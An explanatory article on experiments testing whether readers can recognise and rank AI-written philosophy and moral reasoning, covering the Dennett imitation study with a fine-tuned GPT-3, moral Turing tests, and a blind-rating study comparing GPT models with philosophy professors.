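# Experiments on whether readers can recognise and rank AI-written philosophy and moral reasoning

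## What do these experiments ask readers to do?

Since about 2022, philosophers and psychologists have run experiments in which people read and judge short pieces of philosophy or moral reasoning, some written by humans and some by a computer program. In one of the best known, experts on the American philosopher Daniel Dennett tried to pick out his answers from a program's imitations. In another, American adults compared a program's explanations of why an act is wrong with explanations by university students. The tasks differ a good deal between experiments, and a good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on another.

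The programs are language models, which learn from a very large body of text to predict which "token" (a short run of characters, on average about three quarters of a word) is likely to come next. They write by adding each predicted token to the text so far and then predicting again. Fine-tuning is further training of a general model on a chosen body of text, such as one author's works. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, describe the result as a compromise between the model's original tendencies and the patterns of the new text. A fine-tuned model can therefore pick up an author's turns of phrase and favourite positions without anyone listing them.

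### Three tasks

In source identification, readers say which text a machine wrote and which a person wrote. Blind rating means judging how good a text is without being told who or what wrote it. Researchers often also ask whether the reader agrees with the text.

An invented case shows how recognising AI-written text differs from ranking it. Two texts consider whether it is wrong to read a friend's diary if you fear she may harm herself. A machine wrote the first: "Privacy matters because it protects trust. Since your friend will never learn that you read her diary, her trust will remain intact, and you will have respected her privacy in full." A student wrote the second: "It's a breach of her privacy even if she never finds out. But her life matters more, so I'd read it and tell her afterwards."

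One reader correctly guesses from the even, polished sentences that a machine wrote the first text. She then rates it as the better piece of reasoning because it sounds well written, and she misses its flaw (reading a diary secretly still invades privacy, whether or not it damages trust). Another reader wrongly thinks the student wrote the first text but sees the flaw at once. Both texts conclude that the friend's diary should be read, so a reader who shares that conclusion may agree with both, and the experimenter would learn nothing about the arguments from her agreement.

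Large experiments on poetry have found something similar. In the experiments behind *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, non-expert readers distinguished machine poems from those of well-known poets with 46.6% accuracy, slightly below chance. Yet readers in the same research rated the machine's poems higher.

The tasks also differ in whether anyone can mark the answers. When readers identify the source of a text, the experimenter can mark their answers because she knows who wrote it. Blind ratings can be marked only if someone has independently established which argument is sound. Agreement measures only how much the reader's views overlap with those in the text, and people can agree with a terrible argument for something they already believed. In the experiment with the students' explanations, reported in *Attributions toward Artificial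 Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked "Which response do you agree with more?" alongside questions about which author seemed more intelligent or more virtuous.

Press coverage tends to lose these distinctions. The headline of Neuroscience News' report on that experiment, *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments*, presents readers' preference as a fact about who judges better. The readers had compared short written explanations, and when later asked which ones came from a computer, they answered correctly more often than chance would predict.

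### From Turing's game to the moral Turing test

Source identification goes back to the imitation game, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) as a less vague replacement for the question "Can machines think?" An interrogator in a separate room puts questions to a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. They type their answers so that the interrogator can't use tone of voice as a clue. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions.

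Commentators still disagree about what counts as passing the Turing test. In her encyclopedia entry *The Turing Test*, Proudfoot (2024) describes three ways of scoring the game: some commentators treat Turing's 70% as the pass mark, some require the machine to beat chance at convincing the interrogator that it is the human, and some compare the interrogator's errors with those in the man-and-woman game. She also notes that many later "Turing-style" tests copy only part of the format. Most of the experiments on philosophy and moral reasoning are tests of this kind. Their readers get finished texts and cannot ask follow-up questions, which are the interrogator's main tool.

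Turing saw that a machine could lose his game even if it did something that deserves to be called thinking, because what it did might look very different from what a person does. He called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if some machine does play the game well. In Proudfoot's terms, Turing treated doing well as a sufficient but not a necessary condition for thinking, so a machine that fails might still think.

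Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser applied the Turing test to ethics in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000). In their moral Turing test, the conversation is limited to morality, and a machine passes if judges cannot tell what it says from what a person says. Part of the test's appeal is that nobody has to decide beforehand which ethical theory is correct. They also considered a version based on actions, in which the judge reads paired descriptions of what a human and a machine did in morally significant situations, with all identifying details removed.

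Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that both versions assess only words. A person can correctly say that helping people in need is right, yet never help anyone. That seems a serious problem if the test is supposed to show that a machine is a moral agent, but it matters less if the question is only how readers judge written reasoning.

Allen, Varner and Zinser worried, much as Turing had, that a machine could fail a test of indistinguishability because judges would recognise it by its consistently better actions or answers. They proposed a comparative moral Turing test, in which the judge says whether the machine or the human is less moral, without having to identify which is which. The machine passes if it is not judged less moral than the human, so it could pass with answers that would fail the original test. Aharoni and colleagues adapted this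 idea to written explanations, counting a rating equal to or above the human's as a pass.

Philosophers disagree about whether these tests are worthwhile. *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025) is a short reply to Proudfoot's criticism of a defence of the test from the year before.

Despite its advantage, the comparative version has no answer key. Its result depends on which response the judges consider morally better, so anything that influences them also affects the result, including things that have little to do with morality.

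### Fluency and tracking quality

Fluency means how smooth, clear and polished a text is, regardless of whether its reasoning is sound. Researchers who collect human ratings sometimes separate the two. The rater instructions in *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025), a work on test questions for language models, define fluency as "the ease and naturalness with which the text conveys information" and ask raters to score correctness separately. They also treat machine-sounding phrasing as a lack of fluency. The definition used here leaves that part out, because a text can be polished and still obviously come from a machine.

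Readers track quality if they give higher ratings to the sounder of two equally fluent texts, and if greater fluency alone does not raise their ratings. The table shows invented ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, from one reader who tracks quality and another who tracks only fluency.

| | Polished prose | Plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | Quality reader: 6; fluency reader: 6 | Quality reader: 6; fluency reader: 3 |
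| **Flawed reasoning** | Quality reader: 3; fluency reader: 6 | Quality reader: 3; fluency reader: 3 |

Ratings for all four cells would clearly distinguish these two readers, because the quality reader's scores change from row to row and the fluency reader's from column to column. But suppose the experimenter has only two texts, a sound, polished answer from a machine and a flawed, plain one from a student. Both readers give the first a 6 and the second a 3, so the experimenter can't tell which kind of reader she has.

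Suppose a reader adds *a* points for sound reasoning and *b* points for polish, and assume that the two add up, so the gap between her scores for the machine's answer and the student's is *a* + *b*. The quality reader has *a* = 3 and *b* = 0, the fluency reader has *a* = 0 and *b* = 3, and a third reader who cares equally about both has *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 1.5. The gap is 3 for all three readers.

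Choosing a different pair of cells helps only partly. If both texts are sound and one is more polished, the gap gives *b* and leaves *a* unknown. If one text is sound and plain and the other is flawed and polished, the gap is *a* − *b*. That separates the two readers in the table, since one prefers the first text and the other prefers the second, but a gap of zero could come from a reader who cares a great deal about both soundness and polish or from one who cares about neither. Three cells are enough to recover both *a* and *b*. The fourth tests the assumption that the two effects add up, since polish might count for more when the argument is bad. An experimenter who compares one human text with one machine text may not even know which two cells she is comparing, unless somebody has checked the reasoning separately.

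Real texts are less clear-cut than the table. Aharoni and colleagues point out that style and content may be hard to separate, because readers use cues such as word choice to work out what a text means and so how good it is. A reader who can't follow a badly written argument can't see that it is sound, so it would be odd to call her biased towards polish for marking it down. A fair test would need plain versions that still make the argument completely clear.

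### Chance rates, blinding and cherry-picking

Many identification tasks are forced choices, in which the reader must pick one of a fixed number of texts. The success rate expected from guessing, called the chance rate, is 50% with two texts and 20% with five, as in the Dennett experiment. A score of 50% is therefore no better than guessing when there are two texts, but two and a half times the chance rate when there are five, so raw percentages from different experiments should not be compared directly.

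Psychologists use a measure called sensitivity, or d′, to compare judges' skill across tasks with different numbers of texts. It measures how much a judge's impressions of two kinds of text differ on average, relative to how much those impressions vary from one text to the next. The standard model assumes that the judge picks whichever text makes the strongest impression. Under that model, someone with a d′ of 1 is right about 76% of the time when choosing between two texts and about 49% of the time when choosing among five.

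Luck also matters in a short test. Someone who guesses at random on ten pairs will get more than half of them right about 38% of the time, so a single reader's score means little and researchers look at averages over many readers. An average reliably below chance suggests that readers noticed a difference but mistook which texts were human. In the poetry experiments, for example, readers called the machine's poems human more often than they did poems written by people.

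A low score might also mean that people didn't try very hard. In *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, Köbis and Mossink (2020) found no version of the Turing test in the literature that paid judges for accuracy, so they ran one that did.

Blinding means keeping the source from the reader. Because people may rate a text higher or lower depending on its author, experimenters usually collect ratings before mentioning machines at all. Readers may still suspect a machine without prompting, so a careful experimenter asks them afterwards who they thought had written the texts. Formatting can also reveal the source, so Schwitzgebel and colleagues made the quotation marks and dashes uniform across all their answers. To measure the effect of the label itself, researchers can tell some readers the source and keep it from others. When Köbis and Mossink did this with poems, readers slightly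 preferred the human poems whether or not they knew which was which.

Cherry-picking is having a model produce several outputs and showing readers only the best, which can change an experiment's result. Köbis and Mossink tested this by giving GPT-2, a 2019 model, the opening lines of human poems and letting it continue. Some readers saw the machine poems that the researchers judged best, and others saw machine poems chosen at random. Readers reliably detected the random poems but not the selected ones. However, *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), which reports an experiment on Czech poetry, describes the differences between Köbis and Mossink's two conditions as small, both in detection and in ratings of quality. A claim that readers "cannot tell" is hard to interpret without knowing how many drafts were discarded.

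Researchers also choose the human texts. Köbis and Mossink used poems by untrained participants in their first study and by professional poets in their second. Matching the untrained participants is much easier for a machine than matching the professionals, but a headline could describe either result as matching "humans".

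## Could experts tell a fine-tuned GPT-3 from Daniel Dennett?

In the best-known experiment on philosophy, the human writer was a highly experienced philosopher rather than an untrained participant. Daniel Dennett, who died in 2024, had written for more than fifty years about consciousness, free will, religion and artificial minds, and readers knew him for his wit as well as his arguments. In 2022 Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, and Anna Strasser, a philosopher in Munich, tested whether people could tell his answers to ten questions from those of DigiDan, a GPT-3 model that they and their colleague Matthew Crosby had fine-tuned on his works. Experts on Dennett picked his answer about half the time, compared with the one in five expected from guessing.

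Whether that counts as telling the two apart depends largely on what helped the experts identify Dennett's answers when they were right and what misled them when they were wrong. Results for individual questions are more informative about this than the average.

### How the researchers built DigiDan

Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel (2022) describe the groundwork in *How far can we get in creating a digital replica*. They first fine-tuned a smaller version of GPT-3 on Kant in English translation, then tried a collection of philosophical blog posts, and then turned to Dennett, with his permission. They removed headers, footers, footnotes and reference lists from his texts by hand, because they expected these to make the output look inhuman. They cut the rest into short portions and trained the model to produce each portion from an empty prompt. They also tried using each portion as the prompt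 for the next, to give the model more context, but the outputs were not appreciably better.

Strasser and colleagues thought the better pilot outputs were nearly comparable to what a first-year student might write about Dennett's views, but others got him wrong. When they asked a full-sized version of the model what Dennett would say about whether an AI could have "phenomenal consciousness" (roughly, the felt quality of experience), two of the four outputs leaned towards yes and two towards no. Dennett thought the phrase misleading even when applied to people, so a well-informed answer would have allowed that an AI might be conscious while objecting to the term, which none of the four did. The team predicted that professional philosophers would distinguish Dennett's answers from the machine's more than 80% of the time.

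For the test, Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 in March 2022 on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles, about three million tokens. That is less than 1/100,000 of the nearly 500 billion tokens in GPT-3's original training, but the model went through them four times. Each pass adjusted the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token in Dennett's text a little more probable.

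An answer does well in this procedure by resembling Dennett's text, whether or not its argument is sound. In Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, the linguist Emily Bender called it unsurprising that a model fine-tuned on Dennett's writing produces more text that sounds like him.

### Ten questions and fifty answers

Dennett wrote a paragraph-long answer to each of the ten questions, whose topics included God, free will, the self, animal pain and the work of other philosophers. The team then gave DigiDan the same questions. Each prompt consisted of the word "Interviewer" and the question, followed by the word "Dennett" and a colon. The team left out the excerpts from real interviews that they had found useful in pilot work for showing the model what kind of answer they wanted.

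Eric Schwitzgebel described the rules for choosing the machine's answers in a blog post, *Results* (2022). The researchers set a minimum length for each machine answer of five words fewer than Dennett's, so 44 words if Dennett wrote 49, and cut the text at the first full stop after that point. They discarded outputs that were too short or that contained "Interviewer" or "Dennett", words that could appear if the model invented the next question or described Dennett in the third person. These rules removed about a third of the outputs. The researchers kept the first four remaining answers to each question, regardless of quality, and edited them only to make the punctuation marks uniform.

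The answers weren't quite raw output, but they were far from cherry-picked. Nobody excluded an answer for being silly, and some silly ones reached the readers.

Experts and blog readers saw the five answers to each question in random order and picked the one they thought was Dennett's. Then they rated how much each answer resembled something Dennett might say, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (exactly).

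These two tasks can give different results, as one quiz-taker pointed out in a comment on *The Computerized Philosopher* (2022), the post in which Schwitzgebel invited people to take part. In one of DigiDan's answers about free will, "Dennett" says he is working on a book called *Freedom Evolves*, to appear next year. The real book came out in 2003, so Dennett can't have written that answer in 2022, but it is exactly like something he might have said in 2002. Schwitzgebel conceded the point. Neither task measures the quality of an answer.

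### How the three groups did

| Readers | Number | Average correct | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett | 25 | 5.1 of 10 (51%) | 2 of 10 |
| Blog readers | 302 | 4.8 of 10 (48%) | 2 of 10 |
| Lay readers | 98 | 1.20 of 5 (24%) | 1 of 5 |

Dennett or Strasser nominated the experts. On average, the experts rated Dennett's own answers 3.5 on the likeness scale, between "somewhat" and "a lot" like what he might say, and DigiDan's answers 2.3, close to "a little". One expert got nine of the ten questions right, none got all ten, and most got between three and eight. If every expert had the same 51% chance of getting each question right, luck alone would put about 94% of them between three and eight. The scores are therefore no evidence that a few experts were good judges and the rest were poor ones.

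The experts could have scored 51% even if only one in four of DigiDan's answers was hard to tell from Dennett's, because each question had four machine answers alongside his. An expert who could always rule out three of them, but had to guess between the fourth and Dennett's, would score 50% on average. DigiDan's low average rating is also consistent with several poor answers and one or two good imitations per question. In terms of sensitivity, the experts' average score corresponds to a d′ of about 1.

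The blog readers had more background in philosophy than the general public. They had followed a link from a philosophy blog, 57% reported a graduate degree in philosophy, and 64% said they had read more than 100 pages of Dennett. Even so, it is a little odd that the experts beat them by only three percentage points. Perhaps knowing Dennett's work more than moderately well doesn't help further, or perhaps many of the right answers came from clues that have little to do with his philosophy.

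The lay readers had college degrees and were recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. Each answered five questions. Schwitzgebel and his colleagues assumed that most wouldn't know Dennett, so they told the readers that "a well known philosopher" had written one answer to each question and that a program trained on his works had generated the other four. Anyone who got at least three right earned an extra dollar, which someone guessing would do about 6% of the time. The group averaged 1.20 correct answers, a very small improvement on guessing that comes to about 20 more correct answers over 490 choices.

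The lay readers had to pick out the human's answer, while the experts had to pick out Dennett's and already knew his opinions. The gap between 24% and 51% therefore doesn't measure the value of philosophical expertise in general.

The experts scored 51%, far below the 80% that the team had predicted, and the experiment received much of its attention because this was a surprise. The prediction rested partly on the assumption that people who knew Dennett's work would find his answers obviously his, and on some questions they did.

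### First names and other giveaways

The experts did best on two questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, picking Dennett's answer 80% of the time on one and 76% on the other. In both answers, Dennett used the man's first name. One quiz-taker, commenting on *Results*, said they had worked out that the real Dennett uses first names for people he knows, while a machine trained on books uses surnames. An expert who noticed this could get both questions right without thinking about the philosophy.

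The effect on the average is easy to work out. The 25 experts made 250 choices and got 127 right. Of those, 39 came from the questions about Chalmers and Fodor (20 from one and 19 from the other). Without these two questions, the experts' accuracy is

(127 − 20 − 19) / (250 − 50) = 88 / 200 = 44%.

The adjusted average is still more than twice the chance rate. The adjustment is probably too large, since some experts may have recognised Dennett's opinions of Chalmers and Fodor without the names, and removing the easiest questions while keeping the hardest would lower anyone's average. Replacing the first names with surnames and rerunning the quiz would have been fairer.

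Other readers found other surface clues. One reported scoring eight out of ten, in part by ruling out every answer that contained the phrase "I think". This rule would have helped on the two questions where DigiDan did best against the experts, about robots and about free will. On both questions, three of the four machine answers contain the phrase and Dennett's answer does not. Even a reader who knew nothing about Dennett could have used the rule to avoid the machine answer that fooled the most experts on each question.

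Two readers drew opposite conclusions from the end of Dennett's free will answer, a joke about having to institutionalise anyone who lost the ability to weigh reasons. One said they had recognised Dennett by an ending of this sort. The other, who knew GPT-3's tendency to drift into a neighbouring topic, took the line for a typical machine "swerve". Dennett knew that his answers would appear next to a machine's, and another commenter, P. D. Magnus, wondered whether he would have answered differently in an ordinary interview. Schwitzgebel acknowledged that this knowledge might have influenced Dennett.

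### The robot question

The experts did worst on a question about whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs, and what it would take. The question also covered whether there is an important difference between a human being and a chess-playing machine, to which we might ascribe beliefs as a convenient fiction. Only five of the 25 experts chose Dennett's answer, exactly the proportion expected from random guessing.

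| The answer, in brief | Writer | Experts who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Some robots already have beliefs and desires; look at the work of Rodney Brooks's group at MIT | DigiDan | 11 |
| People and chess computers differ, but not because the computer has some extra kind of inner representation | DigiDan | 8 |
| Today's smart machines have no beliefs because they cannot act on them; the best way to make a robot with beliefs is to have a baby | Dennett | 5 |
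| Building such a robot would be very difficult but not impossible | DigiDan | 1 |
| You should build a robot that works out what it ought to do, and then does it | DigiDan | 0 |

The experts had good reason not to choose the real answer. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett had used a chess computer as his main example of something we can treat as having beliefs. A person playing against a strong program could in principle predict its moves from the physical state of its parts or from its design, but neither method is feasible in practice. Instead, she predicts the move that would be most rational given the program's goals and information. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He wrote that it is then "a small step" to calling the program's information its beliefs and its goals its desires, and that lingering doubts about whether it *really* has them are misplaced.

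His 2022 answer does not flatly contradict this. In the 1971 article, Dennett claims only that ascribing beliefs to the computer works, and he calls its rationality "pinched and artificial". But anyone who knew the theory would expect an answer closer to yes, and DigiDan's most popular answer was a yes that included one of Dennett's favourite examples, Brooks's robots. After the quiz, Dennett told Schwitzgebel that he wished he had added a sentence. He still held that chess computers are agents of a very limited sort, and that we can predict what they do by attributing beliefs and desires to them.

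Schwitzgebel returned to the question in a later post, *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (2025), and wrote that the model's answer was arguably truer to Dennett's writings than Dennett's own. Dennett had grown much more sceptical about AI towards the end of his career, but those late writings are a small part of his work. A model fine-tuned on everything he wrote gives something like an average of his views over the decades, and the experts had presumably formed much the same average. Knowing Dennett's work well may therefore have made a reader *more* likely to get this question wrong. Twenty per cent correct is a poor score for identifying the source, but it is only weak evidence that the experts didn't know his work.

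The eight votes for the answer about inner representations are harder to excuse. That answer grants that there is a very important difference between a chess computer and a human being, but denies that the difference is that "the computer has some extra wonderful sort of internal representation". This is a pragmatic error, meaning that the sentence is grammatical but makes no sense in context, because a denial only makes sense if somebody might believe the thing denied. Plenty of people believe that *humans* have some extra wonderful ingredient, and Dennett spent much of his career arguing that they don't, but nobody thinks the chess computer has it. If the computer and the human being were swapped, the sentence would be a very Dennettian remark. The rest of the sentence has the same reversal, since it denies that the computer has access to its representations in a way that we do not.

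Some of the eight may have missed the slip because they read the sentence as Dennett would have written it. Dennett suggested something similar when he warned Vice about "our involuntary efforts to make sense of anything that looks roughly interpretable". Others may have seen that something was wrong and still thought it the closest match to his views. Nobody recorded the experts' reasons, so there is no way to tell from the vote counts which explanation applies.

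The answer also had an unfair advantage in length. A few days after posting the results, Schwitzgebel found that he had miscounted the length of Dennett's answer, which let this answer run to 77 words against Dennett's 49. Under the length rule, it should have stopped after its first sentence, which contains the error. The extra sentence, which describes the machine's inner representations as a fiction that we use to explain its behaviour, sounds much more like Dennett. Schwitzgebel found two smaller length mistakes on other questions and reported that leaving out all three questions would not materially change the overall result.

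### The free will question

The experts also preferred a machine answer to Dennett's on whether human beings have free will and what kinds of freedom are worth having. Dennett answered both parts in 40 words. He said that you have free will because you can ask for reasons and consider whether they are persuasive, and that you would hate to lose that ability. Eleven experts chose an answer by DigiDan that calls the question huge and complex, mentions that there are different types of freedom, and gives the example of not being physically constrained. It doesn't say whether people have free will or which kinds of freedom are worth having.

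Schwitzgebel thinks experts would find the example tempting because it is a standard talking point among compatibilists, who hold that we can have free will even if earlier causes determine everything we do. Dennett was a prominent compatibilist. One of Schwitzgebel's commenters offered another explanation, which may also be true. The commenter suggested that the experts knew Dennett mainly from books and papers, where he would never be so brief or cryptic, so his real style looked unlike him.

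In both cases the experts passed over Dennett's answer, which Schwitzgebel describes as clever and tightly expressed, for one by DigiDan that he describes as blander. He later concluded that DigiDan had captured the content of Dennett's work better than the style. The experts were apparently matching the answers to Dennett's doctrines, which doesn't mean they were judging the arguments. Their choices on these two questions don't fit well with the idea that machine prose persuades readers by its polish.

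### Was DigiDan just repeating Dennett?

When the researchers presented their early results, some listeners objected that the model might have memorised its training texts. If DigiDan was repeating Dennett's old sentences, the experts who picked its answers were choosing Dennett's own words, and the experiment would show nothing of interest. Schwitzgebel describes two checks for this in another post, *GPT-3 Can Talk Like the Philosopher Daniel Dennett Without Parroting His Words* (2022).

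First the team ran DigiDan's answers through Turnitin, a program universities use to detect plagiarism, with the training texts added to the material it searches. Turnitin reported an overall similarity of 5%, where anything below 10–15% is ordinary for honest work, and it flagged no passage as similar to the training texts. Because Turnitin's method is secret, the team also searched for every string of six or more words shared by DigiDan's answers and the training texts. They found five strings of seven or more words and sixteen of exactly six. The longest has eleven words and mentions Dennett's book *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*. The rest are mostly stock phrases such as "there is no such thing as a".

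The list also provides some evidence, from a single question, against the idea that copied phrases attracted the experts' votes. One of the seven-word strings, "figure out what it ought to do", comes from the robot answer that no expert chose. The far more popular answer about Brooks's robots has no string on the list.

The checks make verbatim copying very unlikely as an explanation. They can't show whether DigiDan produced any new philosophical ideas, since a model can restate an author's familiar arguments in new words, as students often do. The result is interesting even if it produced none. A commenter on the post asked how much Dennett's own ten answers overlapped with his earlier writing, which would be the natural comparison for the 5%. Dennett was still wary of the technology in general and told Vice that GPT-3 was "a sort of automatic plagiarist".

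### What a single short answer leaves out

Schwitzgebel stressed that this was not a Turing test. He had no doubt that experts who could question the model at length would soon realise they were not talking to Dennett. Strasser and colleagues had already listed ways to expose it. GPT-3 could take in only about 1,500 words at once and had no memory beyond that, double negatives confused it, and it did badly when asked about its own earlier responses.

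Short answers also hide much of what philosophers value in one another's work. In 40 or 50 words, a writer can state a position and briefly give a reason, but she can't build an argument in steps, anticipate an objection, or notice that her third point undermines her first. A model that becomes incoherent after two paragraphs will look as competent as one that doesn't, and a very good philosopher has little room to show that she is better than a decent one.

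The quiz was also fairly quick. Schwitzgebel estimated 20 minutes for ten choices and fifty ratings, or two minutes a question. One blog reader who got nine out of ten said he had taken more than an hour. He is only one person, but experts who took longer might have caught the pragmatic error in the robot answer.

### Does sounding like Dennett mean being good?

Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe the same experiment differently in their manuscript and in the published article. In the manuscript's abstract, they ask whether a language model can produce philosophical texts that are difficult to distinguish from those of human philosophers. In the published abstract, they ask whether one can produce "expert-quality philosophical texts". To move from the first question to the second, they have to assume that being hard to distinguish from an expert's writing is a sign of quality.

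Dennett was a first-rate philosopher, so if specialists can't tell a text from his, it seems natural to assume that the text shares some of what makes his work good. An answer that fools many specialists is at least unlikely to be obvious nonsense. An incoherent answer would be a poor candidate for Dennett's, and no expert chose the answer that told the reader to build a robot when the question was whether anyone could.

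Above that level the inference gets much weaker, because the experts had to decide what Dennett would say. An expert who does this perfectly will reject good philosophy and accept weak philosophy whenever Dennett's known opinions require it. If DigiDan had produced a brilliant argument that no machine could ever have beliefs, a competent expert should have rejected it, since Dennett didn't hold that view. The same expert might well have accepted a lazy statement of compatibilism, because Dennett was a compatibilist.

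The data included something close to both cases. Eleven experts accepted the free will answer that didn't answer the question, and eight accepted the robot answer with its reversed sentence. Twenty rejected Dennett's own robot answer, which gives a reason for its conclusion: a thing that cannot act on its beliefs does not have any. Magnus complained that Dennett had been asked whether we *could* build such a robot and had replied with what we have built so far. That is a further problem for the assumption, because if the human answers are uneven, matching them is an uneven standard too.

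Dennett came closer to judging the quality of the answers. He told Vice that most of the machine's answers were "pretty good", that a few were nonsense or obvious failures to get his views right, and that he would sign on to a few of the best "without further ado". But he was mostly judging whether the answers represented him correctly, and he knew that a machine had written them. Schwitzgebel told a commenter that Dennett did not seem struck by the answers' originality.

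A later experiment on fiction suggests how much judgments of likeness and quality can differ. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared short passages that graduates of creative writing programmes and AI models wrote in the style of well-known novelists. Readers saw one human and one AI passage at a time, without knowing which was which, and chose the one closer to the novelist's style and, separately, the one that was better written. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on a single author's complete works, readers with creative writing degrees chose its passages an estimated 74% of the time for style but 58% of the time for quality. The corresponding odds ratios, which compare the odds of choosing the AI passage with the odds of choosing the human one, are 8.16 and 1.87.

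The gap ran the other way for models given only instructions and examples. College-educated general readers had no significant preference between human and machine on style, but they favoured the machine on quality, with an odds ratio of 1.82. So a text's advantage in imitation can be larger or smaller than its advantage in quality. The comparison with DigiDan is loose, because Chakrabarty and colleagues used stories and human imitators, whereas DigiDan was compared with Dennett himself. If anything, though, one would expect a bigger gap in philosophy, because a reader can recognise a view as Dennett's and think it badly mistaken.

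To learn whether DigiDan's answers were good philosophy, the researchers would have had to remove Dennett's name and ask the experts which answer was best argued. In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025), philosophers rated anonymous answers for qualities such as depth and originality. By the final year, they rated a newer system's answers above those of human experts.

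## How does philosophy written by newer models fare with expert readers?

For *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, Yibo Meng and colleagues had 16 Chinese-speaking philosophy scholars and students rate anonymous answers to philosophical questions once a year from 2023 to 2025. Philosophy professors wrote some of the answers and an OpenAI model wrote the rest. The readers scored how good each answer was, whereas the experts on Dennett had to work out what he would say. The model's answers scored well below the professors' in 2023 but above them in 2025. In interviews, though, the readers grew more convinced that a machine can't really do philosophy.

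### Three years of blind ratings

The readers set the questions themselves. Every year each reader proposed at least two that they thought would best distinguish human answers from a machine's, and the whole group reviewed the list. The writers had to argue rigorously that we have free will, for example, or defend the view that beauty is objective against a critic who points out how much tastes differ between cultures. For a question about pain, they had to discuss what it feels like and then say whether they had captured the experience.

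Eleven professors each answered one randomly chosen question a year. The model answered every question, each in a fresh session. The readers had agreed on a guide for scoring six qualities from 1 to 5. For top marks on argumentative rigour, an answer had to be "logically impeccable" and deal capably with complex objections.

| Year | Model | AI average | Professors' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
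| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the model led on all six qualities.

| Quality, 2025 | AI | Professors | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.5 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| Clarity | 4.6 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Coherence | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Argumentative rigour | 4.4 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Philosophical depth | 4.1 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Originality | 3.8 | 3.6 | 0.2 |

The largest lead was on coherence, which the scoring guide defines partly by smooth language and elegant structure. That is roughly what we would expect if fluency partly explained the marks. The second largest lead was on rigour, but this is hard to interpret because the same reader scored each answer on all six criteria. A reader who enjoys an answer's prose may also mark its logic generously (the halo effect). Scoring rigour and coherence separately therefore can't replace a test that shows readers sound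 and flawed arguments in equally good prose.

### What the readers said about AI

In the first interviews, a professor of aesthetics called ChatGPT "a sophisticated parrot". By 2024 most readers had accepted using AI as an assistant that could gather material but not think. Their approval on the attitude questionnaire rose between 2023 and 2024, then dipped in 2025, when their objections became more philosophical. One metaphysician said a model can analyse Kant's "thing-in-itself" (reality as it is apart from our experience of it) but has no life in which to feel cut off from it, and so has no real philosophical problems.

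The rising scores and hardening opinion that Meng and colleagues call a paradox are mostly compatible, because a reader can think an answer excellent and still deny that whatever produced it understands anything. Some of the complaints were also about conversation, which the blind ratings left out. One student said that when he attacked a model's argument about free will with a *reductio ad absurdum* (showing that a claim leads to an absurd conclusion), the model only went back to its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory.

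Originality is the exception, because the readers insisted in interviews that AI merely splices existing ideas together but gave its answers a higher average score for originality than the professors'. Their comments and scores are inconsistent if the difference is real, but it was only 0.2 points, the smallest in the table.

In a revised version published in 2026, Meng and three colleagues call the mismatch a "failure of expectation calibration", meaning that the readers' beliefs about AI did not keep up with the scores they gave it. They also suggest that the study prompted the philosophers to think harder about what is distinctively human in their subject. Justin Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, a post on his philosophy news site Daily Nous, raises a less flattering possibility, "defensive goalpost-moving and stubborn inconsistency", and suspects there is some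 truth in both.

Philosophers outside this panel have also stated a low opinion of language models. In *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 professional philosophers, who did not find the models useful for critical thinking, partly because the models lacked stable memory and consistent beliefs. However, these philosophers were giving opinions about working with a model, not rating anonymous texts.

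### How much can so small a panel support?

The term "expert readers" overstates the panel's expertise. In 2023 only four of the 16 readers were professors and three were undergraduates, so most were junior to the people whose answers they marked. By the final year, 12 readers remained according to the study's text, or 14 according to its table of participants.

The small number of human answers is a bigger problem. Meng and colleagues report averages with no measure of spread and no significance tests, and they describe their analysis as ongoing. A rough calculation is still possible. Suppose that the scores of individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, which is only a guess. The average of 11 answers then has a standard error of 0.6/√11, or about 0.18. If the AI average is equally uncertain, the difference between the two has a standard error of

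√(0.18² + 0.18²) ≈ 0.26.

The AI's overall lead in 2025 was 0.44 points, or about 1.7 standard errors, a little short of the usual threshold of two. Its lead on originality was less than one standard error. The evidence that it improved over the three years looks stronger. It went from 0.60 points behind to 0.44 ahead, a change of 1.04 points, or nearly three standard errors (the standard error of the change is about 0.36, which combines the errors in each year's difference).

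Using the difference between the two averages also accounts for changes in the readers or questions that could have raised both. The professors' average rose by 0.46 over the period, although the same 11 people wrote the answers every year. They may have improved, but the readers may instead have become more generous or the questions easier.

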